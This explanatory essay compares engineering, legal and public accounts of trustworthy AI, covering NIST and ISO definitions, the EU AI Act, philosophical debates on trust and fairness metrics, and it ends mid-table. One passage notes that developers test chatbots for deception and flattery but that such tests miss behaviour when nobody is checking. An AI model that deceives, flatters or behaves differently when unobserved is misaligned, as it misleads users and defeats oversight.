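# How technical, legal and social accounts of AI trustworthiness relate to one another

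## What do engineers, lawyers and the public mean by trustworthy AI?

"Trustworthy AI" describes artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to trust. The term spread through policy after 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines with the phrase in their title. Standards bodies, the US government and the EU's legislators have since based their own documents on the idea. All of these documents use many of the same words for what a trustworthy system should be, such as reliable, transparent and fair.

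Engineers, lawyers and the public judge the trustworthiness of AI in different ways. Engineers take measurements. Lawyers ask who owed which duty to whom, and who is liable if it was breached. A member of the public, such as someone whose loan application a program has just rejected, judges whether the treatment was acceptable, usually without seeing the measurements or knowing the law. These are the technical, legal and social accounts of trustworthiness. A system can do well on one and badly on another, and much AI policy is based on the assumption that this is rare.

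### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, or to a system, under uncertainty. A tenant who steps into her building's lift every morning without a thought trusts it, although a failed brake could injure her and she has never seen the machinery. Her neighbour has heard the lift grinding and doesn't trust it, but he rides it anyway because he has a bad knee and lives on the ninth floor. He relies on the lift without trusting it, just as someone can act on an AI system's output without trusting the system. Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust in something well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. The lift's trustworthiness depends on facts such as whether the cable is sound and whether the landlord pays for servicing.

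People often confuse reliance, trust and trustworthiness when they talk about AI. High usage shows that people rely on a system, though perhaps only because their employer bought it and told them to use it. A survey in which people express confidence in a system shows that they trust it, but neither kind of evidence shows that the system deserves that trust.

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance more sharply. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) quotes Annette Baier's remark that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A tenant may be disappointed in a lift that sticks, but a landlord who forged its service record has betrayed her. The paper therefore proposes keeping the word "trust" for the people who build and deploy AI, and speaking only of reliance on the systems themselves. This rule is defensible,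 but most empirical research asks people whether they trust a system, and the results make little sense under a definition that excludes systems.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some scholars use "trustworthiness" to mean a real attribute of the trusted party, while others use it to mean what the trusting person believes about that party. "Perceived trustworthiness" is a clearer name for the belief.

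### The technical account

Engineers have an official definition of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary that the two international standards bodies published as TS 5723, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition covers information technology in general, and applies to organisations and data as well as products. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), the committee's own history of the work, a group of standards experts arrived at the wording in 2019 by identifying what an inventory of contributions had in common. A fuller standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, reached the draft ballot stage in 2026.

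The definition combines verification with stakeholders' expectations, and only verification is technical. Verification is engineers' work and, according to a note to the definition, includes measurability and demonstration "by means of objective evidence". A lift that carries eight passengers safely but very slowly may meet the expectations of a safety inspector and not those of a tenant who is late for work, and no measurement can settle which of them is the relevant stakeholder. An engineer can therefore start verifying only after somebody has decided whose expectations count.

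There's also some tension between verification and trust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose theory Tropmann-Frick and colleagues summarise, saw trust as a way of acting when one can't know enough to be sure, so a person with complete information wouldn't need it. The tenant doesn't inspect the brake herself, so she depends on the inspector who does.

ISO/IEC give fifteen examples of characteristics that might need verifying, including accountability, accuracy, transparency and usability, but not fairness. The list is only illustrative, so it doesn't exclude fairness, but the omission is a reminder that the vocabulary came from general IT, where how a system treats different social groups was seldom the main concern.

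The best-known American list does include it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it doesn't put people, property or the environment in danger
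- security and resilience: it resists attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: information about it is available, and somebody answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it produced an output and what the output means
- privacy: it helps to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

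NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from TS 5723. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. A diagnostic program that gives wrong diagnoses isn't trustworthy, however well it protects privacy. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal such a tradeoff without showing how to resolve it, and it leaves the choice of metrics, and of the threshold for each, to human judgement. It also describes trustworthiness as "a social concept", which means that the framework supplies less of a test than its list of characteristics suggests.

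The framework is voluntary. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text on fairness mentions "equality and equity", so fairness looks like the characteristic most likely to change, though NIST hasn't announced what it will do. The seven characteristics remain in use for now, and a concept note that NIST released in April 2026 for operators of critical infrastructure still relies on the framework's definitions of them.

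### The legal account

In Europe the legal account began with the 2019 ethics guidelines, which, as the European Commission presents them, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists the four principles the expert group started from: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these. People should keep the power to make their own decisions and to oversee the system. The system should be safe and technically robust; respect privacy and handle data properly; be transparent; treat a diverse public fairly and without discrimination; and serve the wellbeing of society and the environment. Somebody should be accountable for it. These requirements largely overlap with NIST's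 list, but NIST has no heading for human oversight or for the wellbeing of society and the environment, both of which concern the world around a system more than the system itself.

The guidelines were not legally binding, so a company could ignore the statement that AI systems *should* empower human beings without breaking the law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created legal duties for some systems and specified who must meet them. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. The Act bans a few practices, places heavy duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, requires disclosure in certain other cases (a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine), and leaves most other software alone.

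A system counts as high-risk if it serves a use that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, or if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift.

Under the Act, the provider of a program that ranks job applications, for example, must manage its risks, check the training data for quality and bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write instructions for deployers, and design the program so that people can oversee it. The program must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The employer who deploys it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. Most of the 2019 requirements are recognisable in these duties, but for high-risk systems the Act leaves environmental wellbeing mainly to voluntary codes of conduct.

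This is not yet a finished legal test, for two reasons. First, "appropriate" has no numerical threshold, and the EU is relying on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, to supply the detail. Second, the duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on older law. Discrimination, data protection and liability rules apply to decisions that involve AI much as they do to other decisions, and they are as much a part of the legal account as the Act.

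The Act hardly regulates trustworthiness by name. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues found the term in only two of its binding articles: Article 1, on the Act's purpose, and Article 95, on the voluntary codes. Providers have a legal duty to keep logs, for example, but none to be trustworthy. The legislators assumed instead that trust will follow once the law reduces risk to an acceptable level. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues doubt this and call acceptable risk at best a necessary condition for trustworthiness. They also question whether legality by itself creates trust, which depends on people and can't be determined from the statute.

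### The social account

Researchers who study trust in AI often borrow a model of trust between people in organisations, which the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995. In this model, we judge someone's trustworthiness by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wishing the trusting person well, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mehrotra and colleagues list seven papers from one AI conference that use these three criteria unchanged, and an eighth that adds predictability.

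The concept of ability is easy to extend from people to machines. If a job applicant wonders whether a ranking program can tell good candidates from bad ones, error rates and robustness tests are at least the right kind of evidence.

Benevolence is much harder to judge, because the applicant would need to know whether anybody involved wanted things to go well for her. The program has no wishes on the matter, or none that anyone knows how to establish. The employer does, but may mainly want to get through two thousand applications by Friday. She can't learn this from a test of the program's accuracy, because a considerate employer and a callous one could use the same program with the same error rates.

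Integrity can perhaps be measured only in part. An engineer can check whether the program follows a stated rule, such as ignoring gaps in employment. But it is up to the applicant and whoever chose the rule to judge whether scoring people on such gaps is acceptable, and two applicants may well disagree.

Chatbot developers do test for deception and flattery, which comes closer to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman meant by trustworthiness. But these tests measure behaviour under test conditions, and people care about benevolence and integrity largely because they affect behaviour when nobody is checking.

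Researchers use questionnaires about benevolence and integrity, but the answers measure *perceived* trustworthiness, which a friendly tone or a confident explanation might raise without any change in the system. Companies also have a motive to raise it. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a firm whose customers trust its product too much would have to publish unflattering information to correct them, which would hurt its own sales. Researchers should therefore test whether people's trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the system performs in the case at hand.

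The social account also covers more than the three factors, and people other than users. The applicant never chose the ranking program and may never learn its name. She can accept that its predictions are accurate and still object to the lack of a reason for her rejection, or to the use of a program at all. Mehrotra and colleagues observe that in criminal justice, fair procedure and legitimacy matter as much as accuracy.

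### From a property to a measurement

Nobody can measure fairness or trustworthiness directly, so someone has to choose a measurable quantity to stand for the property. This choice is called operationalisation. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), brought the idea into machine learning from the quantitative social sciences, along with the concept of construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it stands for.

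The ranking program shows how this can go wrong. It is meant to find good candidates, which is an abstract goal. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, a usual way to evaluate such systems is to compare their selections with past hiring decisions and with how employees later performed. Past decisions are easy to count, but suppose that earlier managers passed over women whose CVs were as strong as the men's. A program that reproduces 95 per cent of those managers' decisions will also reproduce most of their bias, and the evaluation will count that bias as accuracy. The 95 per cent figure is precise and reproducible, but it measures agreement with past managers rather than the ability to find good candidates, as the employer claims.

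Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several checks. These include whether a measure covers the whole property, whether it agrees with other credible measures, whether it predicts what the property ought to predict, and what happens once people start using it. NIST describes a case that fails on coverage, in which a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. In *Measure*, its advice on measurement, NIST also asks organisations to document any characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. That's sensible, since unmeasured characteristics tend to drop out of the discussion.

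Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as an essentially contested concept, one on which reasonable people hold different theories. On this view, some disputes over the best fairness metric are really disputes over what fairness is, and better statistics won't settle them.

A measurement could capture exactly what engineers mean by a word such as "fairness" and miss what a judge means by it. This raises two questions about fairness, transparency and reliability. The first is whether a system that passes the technical test also passes the legal one. The second is whether passing either test leads the people who use the system, or live with its decisions, to judge it acceptable. The technical, legal and public accounts can correspond more or less closely. Passing one test might guarantee passing another, or it might only be evidence that the system would pass. The correspondence is close for lifts,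 where inspectors apply engineers' tests and tenants mostly ride without worrying. For AI, it has to be examined separately for each property.

### Which account dominates research

Mehrotra and colleagues studied how researchers understand trustworthiness. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They found the word "trustworthiness" in 241 papers and selected 43 of them for close reading. They conclude that the research stresses technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. Transparency came up as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability in 12, and safety and reliability in 3 each. In 34 papers, they found no explicit attempt to verify or validate trustworthiness.

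The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out papers that discuss trustworthiness without measuring or otherwise operationalising it, which excluded much of the philosophy and presumably much of the legal scholarship. Their counts are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests, since a number of the papers studied people. Nine papers used technical measures such as precision and recall, while eleven used interviews, surveys or similar qualitative methods and seven observed whether people relied on a system (a paper could appear in more than one category).

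However, they mostly contribute evidence about perceptions and reliance, and the reviewers' stronger criticism is that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. The reviewers also report that in 32 of the papers, the values behind the work did not carry over directly into what it achieved. Their example is a study that aimed to help people assess the fairness of automated decisions, but measured how well explanations worked on participants in a controlled experiment who had not actually been refused a loan. This is a problem of construct validity, which arises as easily in social research as in technical research.

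Law appears in these papers mainly as a motive for the work. About half cited compliance with regulations and guidelines or ethical considerations, which the review groups in one category, but only two took AI policies and standards as their area of application. Mehrotra and colleagues propose extending the survey to NeurIPS and the other large machine-learning conferences. The tilt towards the technical account is presumably steeper there, since both conferences in the current survey exist to bring disciplines together.

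## Who or what has to be trustworthy, and who decides when it is?

The EU's 2019 guidelines called for trust in the technology itself, in the people and organisations behind it, and in the whole system of people and machines in which it works. Some philosophers think the technology itself can't be trustworthy. The dispute affects who has to answer when something goes wrong. If only people and organisations can be trustworthy, then when a program treats job applicants badly, some person or organisation must still answer for it after the software is fixed.

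### The case for mere reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. The argument develops Annette Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment.

Ryan breaks trust down into five components. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it fails. She would have reason to feel betrayed by a failure, and she expects the other party to act from the right sort of motive. Ryan accepts that the first three can apply to AI, since a passenger in a self-driving car can be confident in the car, believe it competent and be vulnerable if it fails. In Ryan's view, AI does not meet the conditions of betrayal and motive.

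Philosophers disagree about what the right motive is. Some require goodwill, meaning that the trusted party is moved by knowing that somebody is counting on it. Others require the trusted party to be committed to doing what it ought to do, and people can hold it responsible for that commitment. In Ryan's view, today's AI fails both requirements because it doesn't care about anyone and can't be held responsible. On a third, "rational" account, trust is just a prediction from past behaviour, and motive is irrelevant. AI could satisfy this account, but Ryan regards it as describing reliance rather than trust, and borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour accurately, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

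The example works as an objection to the rational account of trust between people, but it doesn't settle what trust in a machine would require, because the employer has a bad motive and a machine may have no motive.

Ryan's more practical argument is that manufacturers should not be able to blame a self-driving car for a crash caused by a fault in its decision-making. Calling the car trustworthy makes it easier for them to do so, because something that can earn trust sounds as if it can also be held responsible. Ryan does think organisations can be trusted. A buyer on eBay, for example, relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the company to deal with fraud. On this view, engineers can test whether software is reliable, but only the people and companies who build and use it can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

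Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that this conflicts with how people talk. We say that we trust our own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and a theory on which this is a mistake has to explain why we keep making it. One explanation, given in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, is that such talk is metaphorical and is really about the people who design or use the tool. That seems right for a new car from a respected manufacturer, but less so for the wreck, whose designers may have done an excellent job.

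Kelp and Simion also define trustworthiness positively, as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, a machine can have obligations because it has functions. A heart ought to pump blood and a satnav ought to find an accurate route, at least when working normally under normal conditions. An AI system is therefore trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to fulfil its function in the way its designers intended or in the way that was selected for its past success.

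Critics objected using the example of YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, and it does this very well by promoting conspiracy theories, then it seems to be extremely trustworthy on Kelp and Simion's account. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but add that it isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. Their reply is consistent, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the function. A program built to reproduce past hiring decisions would be trustworthy at that even if the managers who made those decisions had been biased.

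*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a tool can have commitments or obligations at all. A satnav that finds bad routes is defective, and talk of "obligation" may add only a moral tone. Kelp and Simion argue that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, because some systems now diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust. This is a good reason to want patients to use accurate tools, but a weak reason to believe that the tools have obligations.

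### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) leave motives out of their account of trust. They draw on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who held that commitment, not goodwill, distinguishes trust from reliance (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a colleague happens to bring too much lunch every day, you may rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust because he has made no commitment to share them.

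For Jacovi and colleagues, the commitment is a "contract", by which they mean any stated expectation of what the system will do. Their definitions are short:

- An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

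A model is therefore trustworthy only with respect to a particular contract in a particular setting. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit, since people often think they agree about it when they don't. "Trust that the model is correct", for example, can mean something other than trust in its overall accuracy. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, no better than chance. But if its correct answers cluster in certain groups of applicants, and an explanation reveals which groups, a loan officer can know when to believe it. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer can now anticipate its errors, which Jacovi and colleagues take to be what people want when they want to trust a model's answers.

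Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so trusting a system that deserves it is not enough. Suppose a large budget has given a medical program both a beautiful interface and excellent predictions. A doctor who trusts the program because of its interface has unwarranted trust, since she would still trust it if someone ruined the predictions. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The change in trust shows how much of it was warranted, which few questionnaires could measure.

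On this account the model itself has to pass the test, which suits engineers. But most users can't inspect a model and have to rely on someone's evaluation of it, so the evaluation has to be trustworthy too. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an evaluation assumes that the test data represent the cases the model will be used on, that those cases won't change much over time, and that the metric measures whether the model keeps the contract. A user who can't check these assumptions has to trust the expert who did, as people ordinarily trust one another.

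The account also does not determine who writes the contract. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from the EU's 2019 guidelines, but a requirement such as "avoid unfair bias" is too vague to test until someone decides which bias is unfair. People also face different risks from the same model. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves, so a model could fully meet the officer's contract and still routinely violate the applicant's. Jacovi and colleagues also count an applicant as trusting the model only if she has some choice about whether to use it, and people seeking loans or jobs often have none.

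### Trust in the institutions around a system

If both the philosophers' objection and the contract account lead back to people, it is natural to assess the people directly. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trust in an AI system always depends on trust in the professionals, institutions and complaint procedures around it, and on how those institutions have treated people in the past. If a welfare office has wrongly accused someone of fraud, that person has good reason to distrust its new software, whatever certificates the software has. Amugongo and colleagues draw on the African philosophy of Ubuntu to argue that trust grows through long relationships with communities, and that developers can't build it into a product.

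This is convincing as a description of how trust forms, but it provides no test. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) try to construct one in *Beyond the algorithm*. They divide an AI system into four "nodes": the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social system that deals with harm. Each node has its own attributes, such as reliability for the technology and competence for the professionals, and each attribute has a minimum threshold that depends on the setting. The attributes are ranked by priority, with reliability first. If any high-priority attribute misses its threshold, the whole AI system is untrustworthy, however strong its other attributes are. If they all pass, a weighted total gives the degree of trustworthiness.

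Song and colleagues apply this to two imaginary programs for detecting breast cancer. One is about 95 per cent accurate, but its developers are secretive, the doctors can't interpret its results, and no law establishes who is liable for mistakes. The other is less than 70 per cent accurate, but its developers are candid about its faults and there is a good liability system, though the doctors are no better trained. Both networks fail, but Song and colleagues judge the inaccurate program to be the worse case because it fails on reliability. They acknowledge that many people may have the opposite intuition.

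Under this scheme, the lift, the lift company, the landlord and the inspectorate must all pass. Such a strict requirement is probably right for anything that can injure people, though it may not be strict enough. In a 2024 reply to Song's earlier sketch of the network idea, Kelp and Simion pointed out that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. They gave systemic racism as an example. The 2026 scheme requires developers to be fair, which may not help if the injustice comes from how the parts of the network fit together.

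Setting the thresholds is also difficult. Song and colleagues admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and propose that experts, developers and regulators agree on them democratically. Their own example shows why this may be hard. They describe CV selection as a low-stakes use in which lower accuracy might be acceptable, but the EU's AI Act lists it as high-risk. Both views are reasonable, but the threshold can't be based on both.

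### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The AI Act has to set such thresholds or let someone else set them. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) criticises how it does so. The paper is about AI in public services and analyses the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators changed the text considerably before adopting it in 2024, so each step of the argument needs checking against the final version.

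Laux and colleagues first claim that the proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. It prohibited practices whose risks were "unacceptable", required that the residual risks of high-risk systems (those that remain after precautions) be acceptable, and treated a conformity assessment before sale as the means of ensuring "a high level of trustworthiness". All of this remains in the final law. The rule on residual risk is now Article 9(5), under which both the relevant residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

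"Equated" is a little strong, since a provider whose risks were acceptable would still break the law if it kept no logs. But the final text is narrower than the proposal in one respect, because Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Redesigning a program would not, for example, satisfy a job applicant who objects to having a program rank her at all.

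Acceptability is a value judgement. Suppose that a ranking program rejects one good candidate in fifty. Engineers can estimate this rate, but not whether it is acceptable. The employer may argue that tired human recruiters could easily do worse. A rejected candidate may reply that a tired recruiter works for one company, whereas this program has rejected her at all forty companies that use it. They may agree on every number and still disagree about whether the error rate is acceptable. Article 9(5) sets no threshold, and its passive verb leaves open who does the judging.

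In practice, it is mostly the provider who decides whether an AI system is trustworthy. Laux and colleagues describe a long dispute in risk regulation between a paternalistic and a participatory approach. Paternalists want experts to decide, because they think lay people and politicians are bad at weighing the costs and benefits of a new technology. Supporters of participation reply that knowing more about a risk doesn't entitle experts to decide which risks other people should bear. Laux and colleagues find the proposal largely paternalistic, with the added problem that its experts work for companies that want to sell the system.

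The adopted Act keeps this arrangement. The provider manages the risks and, for most of the listed uses, may also assess its own conformity. Harmonised standards will guide its judgement, but the committees that write them have their own membership problems. Under a recital, which explains the law without creating duties, providers should document their choices and, where relevant, consult experts and outside stakeholders.

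The legislators strengthened the position of people affected by AI systems. Laux and colleagues had found that the proposal gave these people no defined role. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score credit, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. People can complain to a regulator under Article 85, and Article 86 gives those affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. A body that advises the Commission must include civil society as well as industry. Most of these gains help people after a system has gone on sale. Article 27 applies earlier, but it binds the deployer and leaves out most private employers. None of the additions gives the job applicant a say in whether the program's residual risk was acceptable.

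Laux and colleagues also argue that nobody can settle trustworthiness before a product goes on sale. It has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and somebody must use the procedures for holding developers to account. A complaints office that nobody contacts is weak evidence that all is well. This objection is sound in general, but it damages the Act less than the other objections do. Even the 2021 proposal required risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after sale, and the adopted Article 9(2) calls for a "continuous iterative process" with regular review. The objection still applies in part, because the formal assessment and the mark of conformity come before sale and the provider does most of the monitoring afterwards.

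Laux and colleagues also claim that the Act is unlikely to increase trust by itself, but the evidence for this is thin. Their search for research on trust in public-sector AI returned 541 papers, of which 22 met their criteria. Only nine of those were empirical, and none had participants from the EU. Their conceptual argument doesn't depend on these studies, but a prediction about how Europeans will react does.

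Studies of risk find that people who trust an institution tend to accept the risks it regulates, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, Europeans will accept AI's risks only if they already trust the EU AI Act and those who enforce it. If acceptance comes first, it depends on how AI performs and how people feel about it, and the wording of the regulation may have little effect.

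### The Act as a setting for justified trust

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, read the Act more favourably. They examine the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, focusing on digital health, and explicitly reject the charge that it conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. In their view, the Act uses acceptable risk as a tool for aligning AI systems with regulation, not as a definition of trustworthiness.

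Ho and Caals treat trust as a social arrangement more than a private judgement. A patient can't check the training of every nurse and pharmacist in a hospital. She depends on procedures that divide up the work of checking, and her trust is reasonable if the procedures are good and the staff follow them in earnest. Ho and Caals think the EU AI Act builds something similar for AI. Providers manage and document risks, regulators inspect, an EU-level AI Office coordinates, and a CE mark shows buyers that a high-risk system conforms. Ho and Caals call these requirements "proxies of trustworthiness", signs that people can use when they can't examine the system itself.

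This fits the tenant in her lift, who takes the certificate on the wall as a sign that somebody has inspected the lift. The idea also answers part of the complaint about experts, because everyone leaves most technical judgements to others, and a law that required each citizen to evaluate each program would protect nobody.

But a proxy justifies trust only if it tracks what it stands for, as Jacovi and colleagues argue about evaluations. Lift inspectors can learn which faults matter from a long record of accidents and near-accidents. The makers of the AI Act's proxies have much less evidence to learn from. The duties behind the CE mark for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is too early to say whether the Act does what Ho and Caals describe it as designed to do.

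Ho and Caals are most interesting on cases where the usual proxies for trustworthiness are unavailable. Under the EU AI Act, member states must set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The company and the regulator agree on a plan covering aims, methods and conditions. A company that follows the plan in good faith faces no fines under the Act, though it stays liable for damage to others. Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, usually with the informed consent of the people they test on, who may withdraw at any time. Ho and Caals call the resulting trust "participatory", because the parties negotiate what counts as trustworthy behaviour and can revise it as they learn.

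That comes close to what Laux and colleagues wanted, but only for a small number of systems and a select group of participants. The company and the regulator negotiate the sandbox plan. The Act encourages regulators to involve civil society organisations where appropriate, but doesn't give those organisations a part in the negotiation. Individuals have more power over real-world testing because they can refuse consent, but this doesn't let them help set the test's terms. Neither mechanism helps with an ordinary product on general sale. For those products, Ho and Caals rely on the risk management system, and they don't discuss who decides that the residual risk is acceptable.

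### Other governments, other definitions

Outside the EU, the legal meaning of trustworthy AI depends a good deal on which government uses the phrase and whether it is regulating the market or its own purchases.

In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on promoting the use of trustworthy AI in the US federal government. It sets out nine principles for federal agencies that design, buy or use AI for purposes other than defence and national security. Their use of AI must be: lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. Fairness is not a separate principle, although the lawfulness principle covers civil rights. Because the order is addressed to agencies, the government has to be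 trustworthy as a user of AI, an approach Ryan would presumably support. The order gives citizens no rights they could enforce in court, and agencies largely judge their own compliance.

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, sets requirements for the product. It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool and shouldn't manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

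The 2025 order covers bias in the sense of political slant in a model's answers, whereas engineers who test for bias usually compare a system's errors or outcomes between groups of people, as the US standards institute's framework recommends. A chatbot could be politically neutral and still recommend men more often than women with the same CV, and the order doesn't cover ranking programs that contain no language model. Under the order, the buyer decides which judgements are ideological, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier doesn't comply.

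The later order is framed as building on the earlier one and didn't revoke it, so both definitions apply. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the new principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Neither order defines trustworthy AI for private companies that sell to private customers. Those companies are still subject to ordinary law on matters such as discrimination and product safety.

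South Korea does regulate the market, through a framework law on AI that has been in force since 22 January 2026. The law's title refers to both the development of the industry and a foundation of trust. The Korean word *sinroeseong* can mean either "reliability" or "trustworthiness", so the distinction on which Ryan's argument depends is hard to draw in the language of the statute.

The law's strictest general duties cover "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk systems and includes AI used in hiring and loan decisions. Operators must manage risks, protect users, keep records and have people supervise the system. They must also plan how to explain its results, as far as technically feasible. The law defines "affected persons" as those whose lives, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects, and provides that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation.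 The EU's Act gives affected persons rights but doesn't include the term in its list of definitions.

An operator in South Korea must first decide for itself whether its system is high-impact, much as a provider in the EU judges its own residual risk, but the operator can ask the science ministry to confirm its decision. The penalties are mild compared with the EU's. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government promised companies at least a year's grace before imposing any.

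## Does satisfying a fairness metric make a system lawful?

The EU and South Korea both leave companies to make the first judgement about their own systems. Engineers usually judge a system's fairness by computing a fairness metric, a statistic that compares the system's outcomes or errors between groups of people. A score alone doesn't determine whether the system is lawful. A system can seldom satisfy all the common metrics at once, and discrimination law depends partly on questions that none of them covers. But courts do accept statistics as evidence, and there may be little other evidence about automated decisions.

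### Three metrics that conflict

Suppose that a program labels defendants as high-risk or low-risk, according to whether it predicts that they will reoffend. Let Ŷ = 1 mean a high-risk label, let Y = 1 mean that the person does go on to reoffend, and let A be the person's group, either a or b. Three well-known metrics are:

- Demographic parity: the program labels the same share of each group high-risk, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
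- Equalised odds: among people who reoffend, the program labels the same share of each group high-risk, and it does the same among people who don't. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- Equal predictive value: a high-risk label is right equally often in each group, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Equalised odds requires two error rates to match. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk. Equal predictive value concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects these quantities with the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends:

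FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

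If two groups have different base rates, the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group a reoffends and only a fifth of group b does. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
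| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
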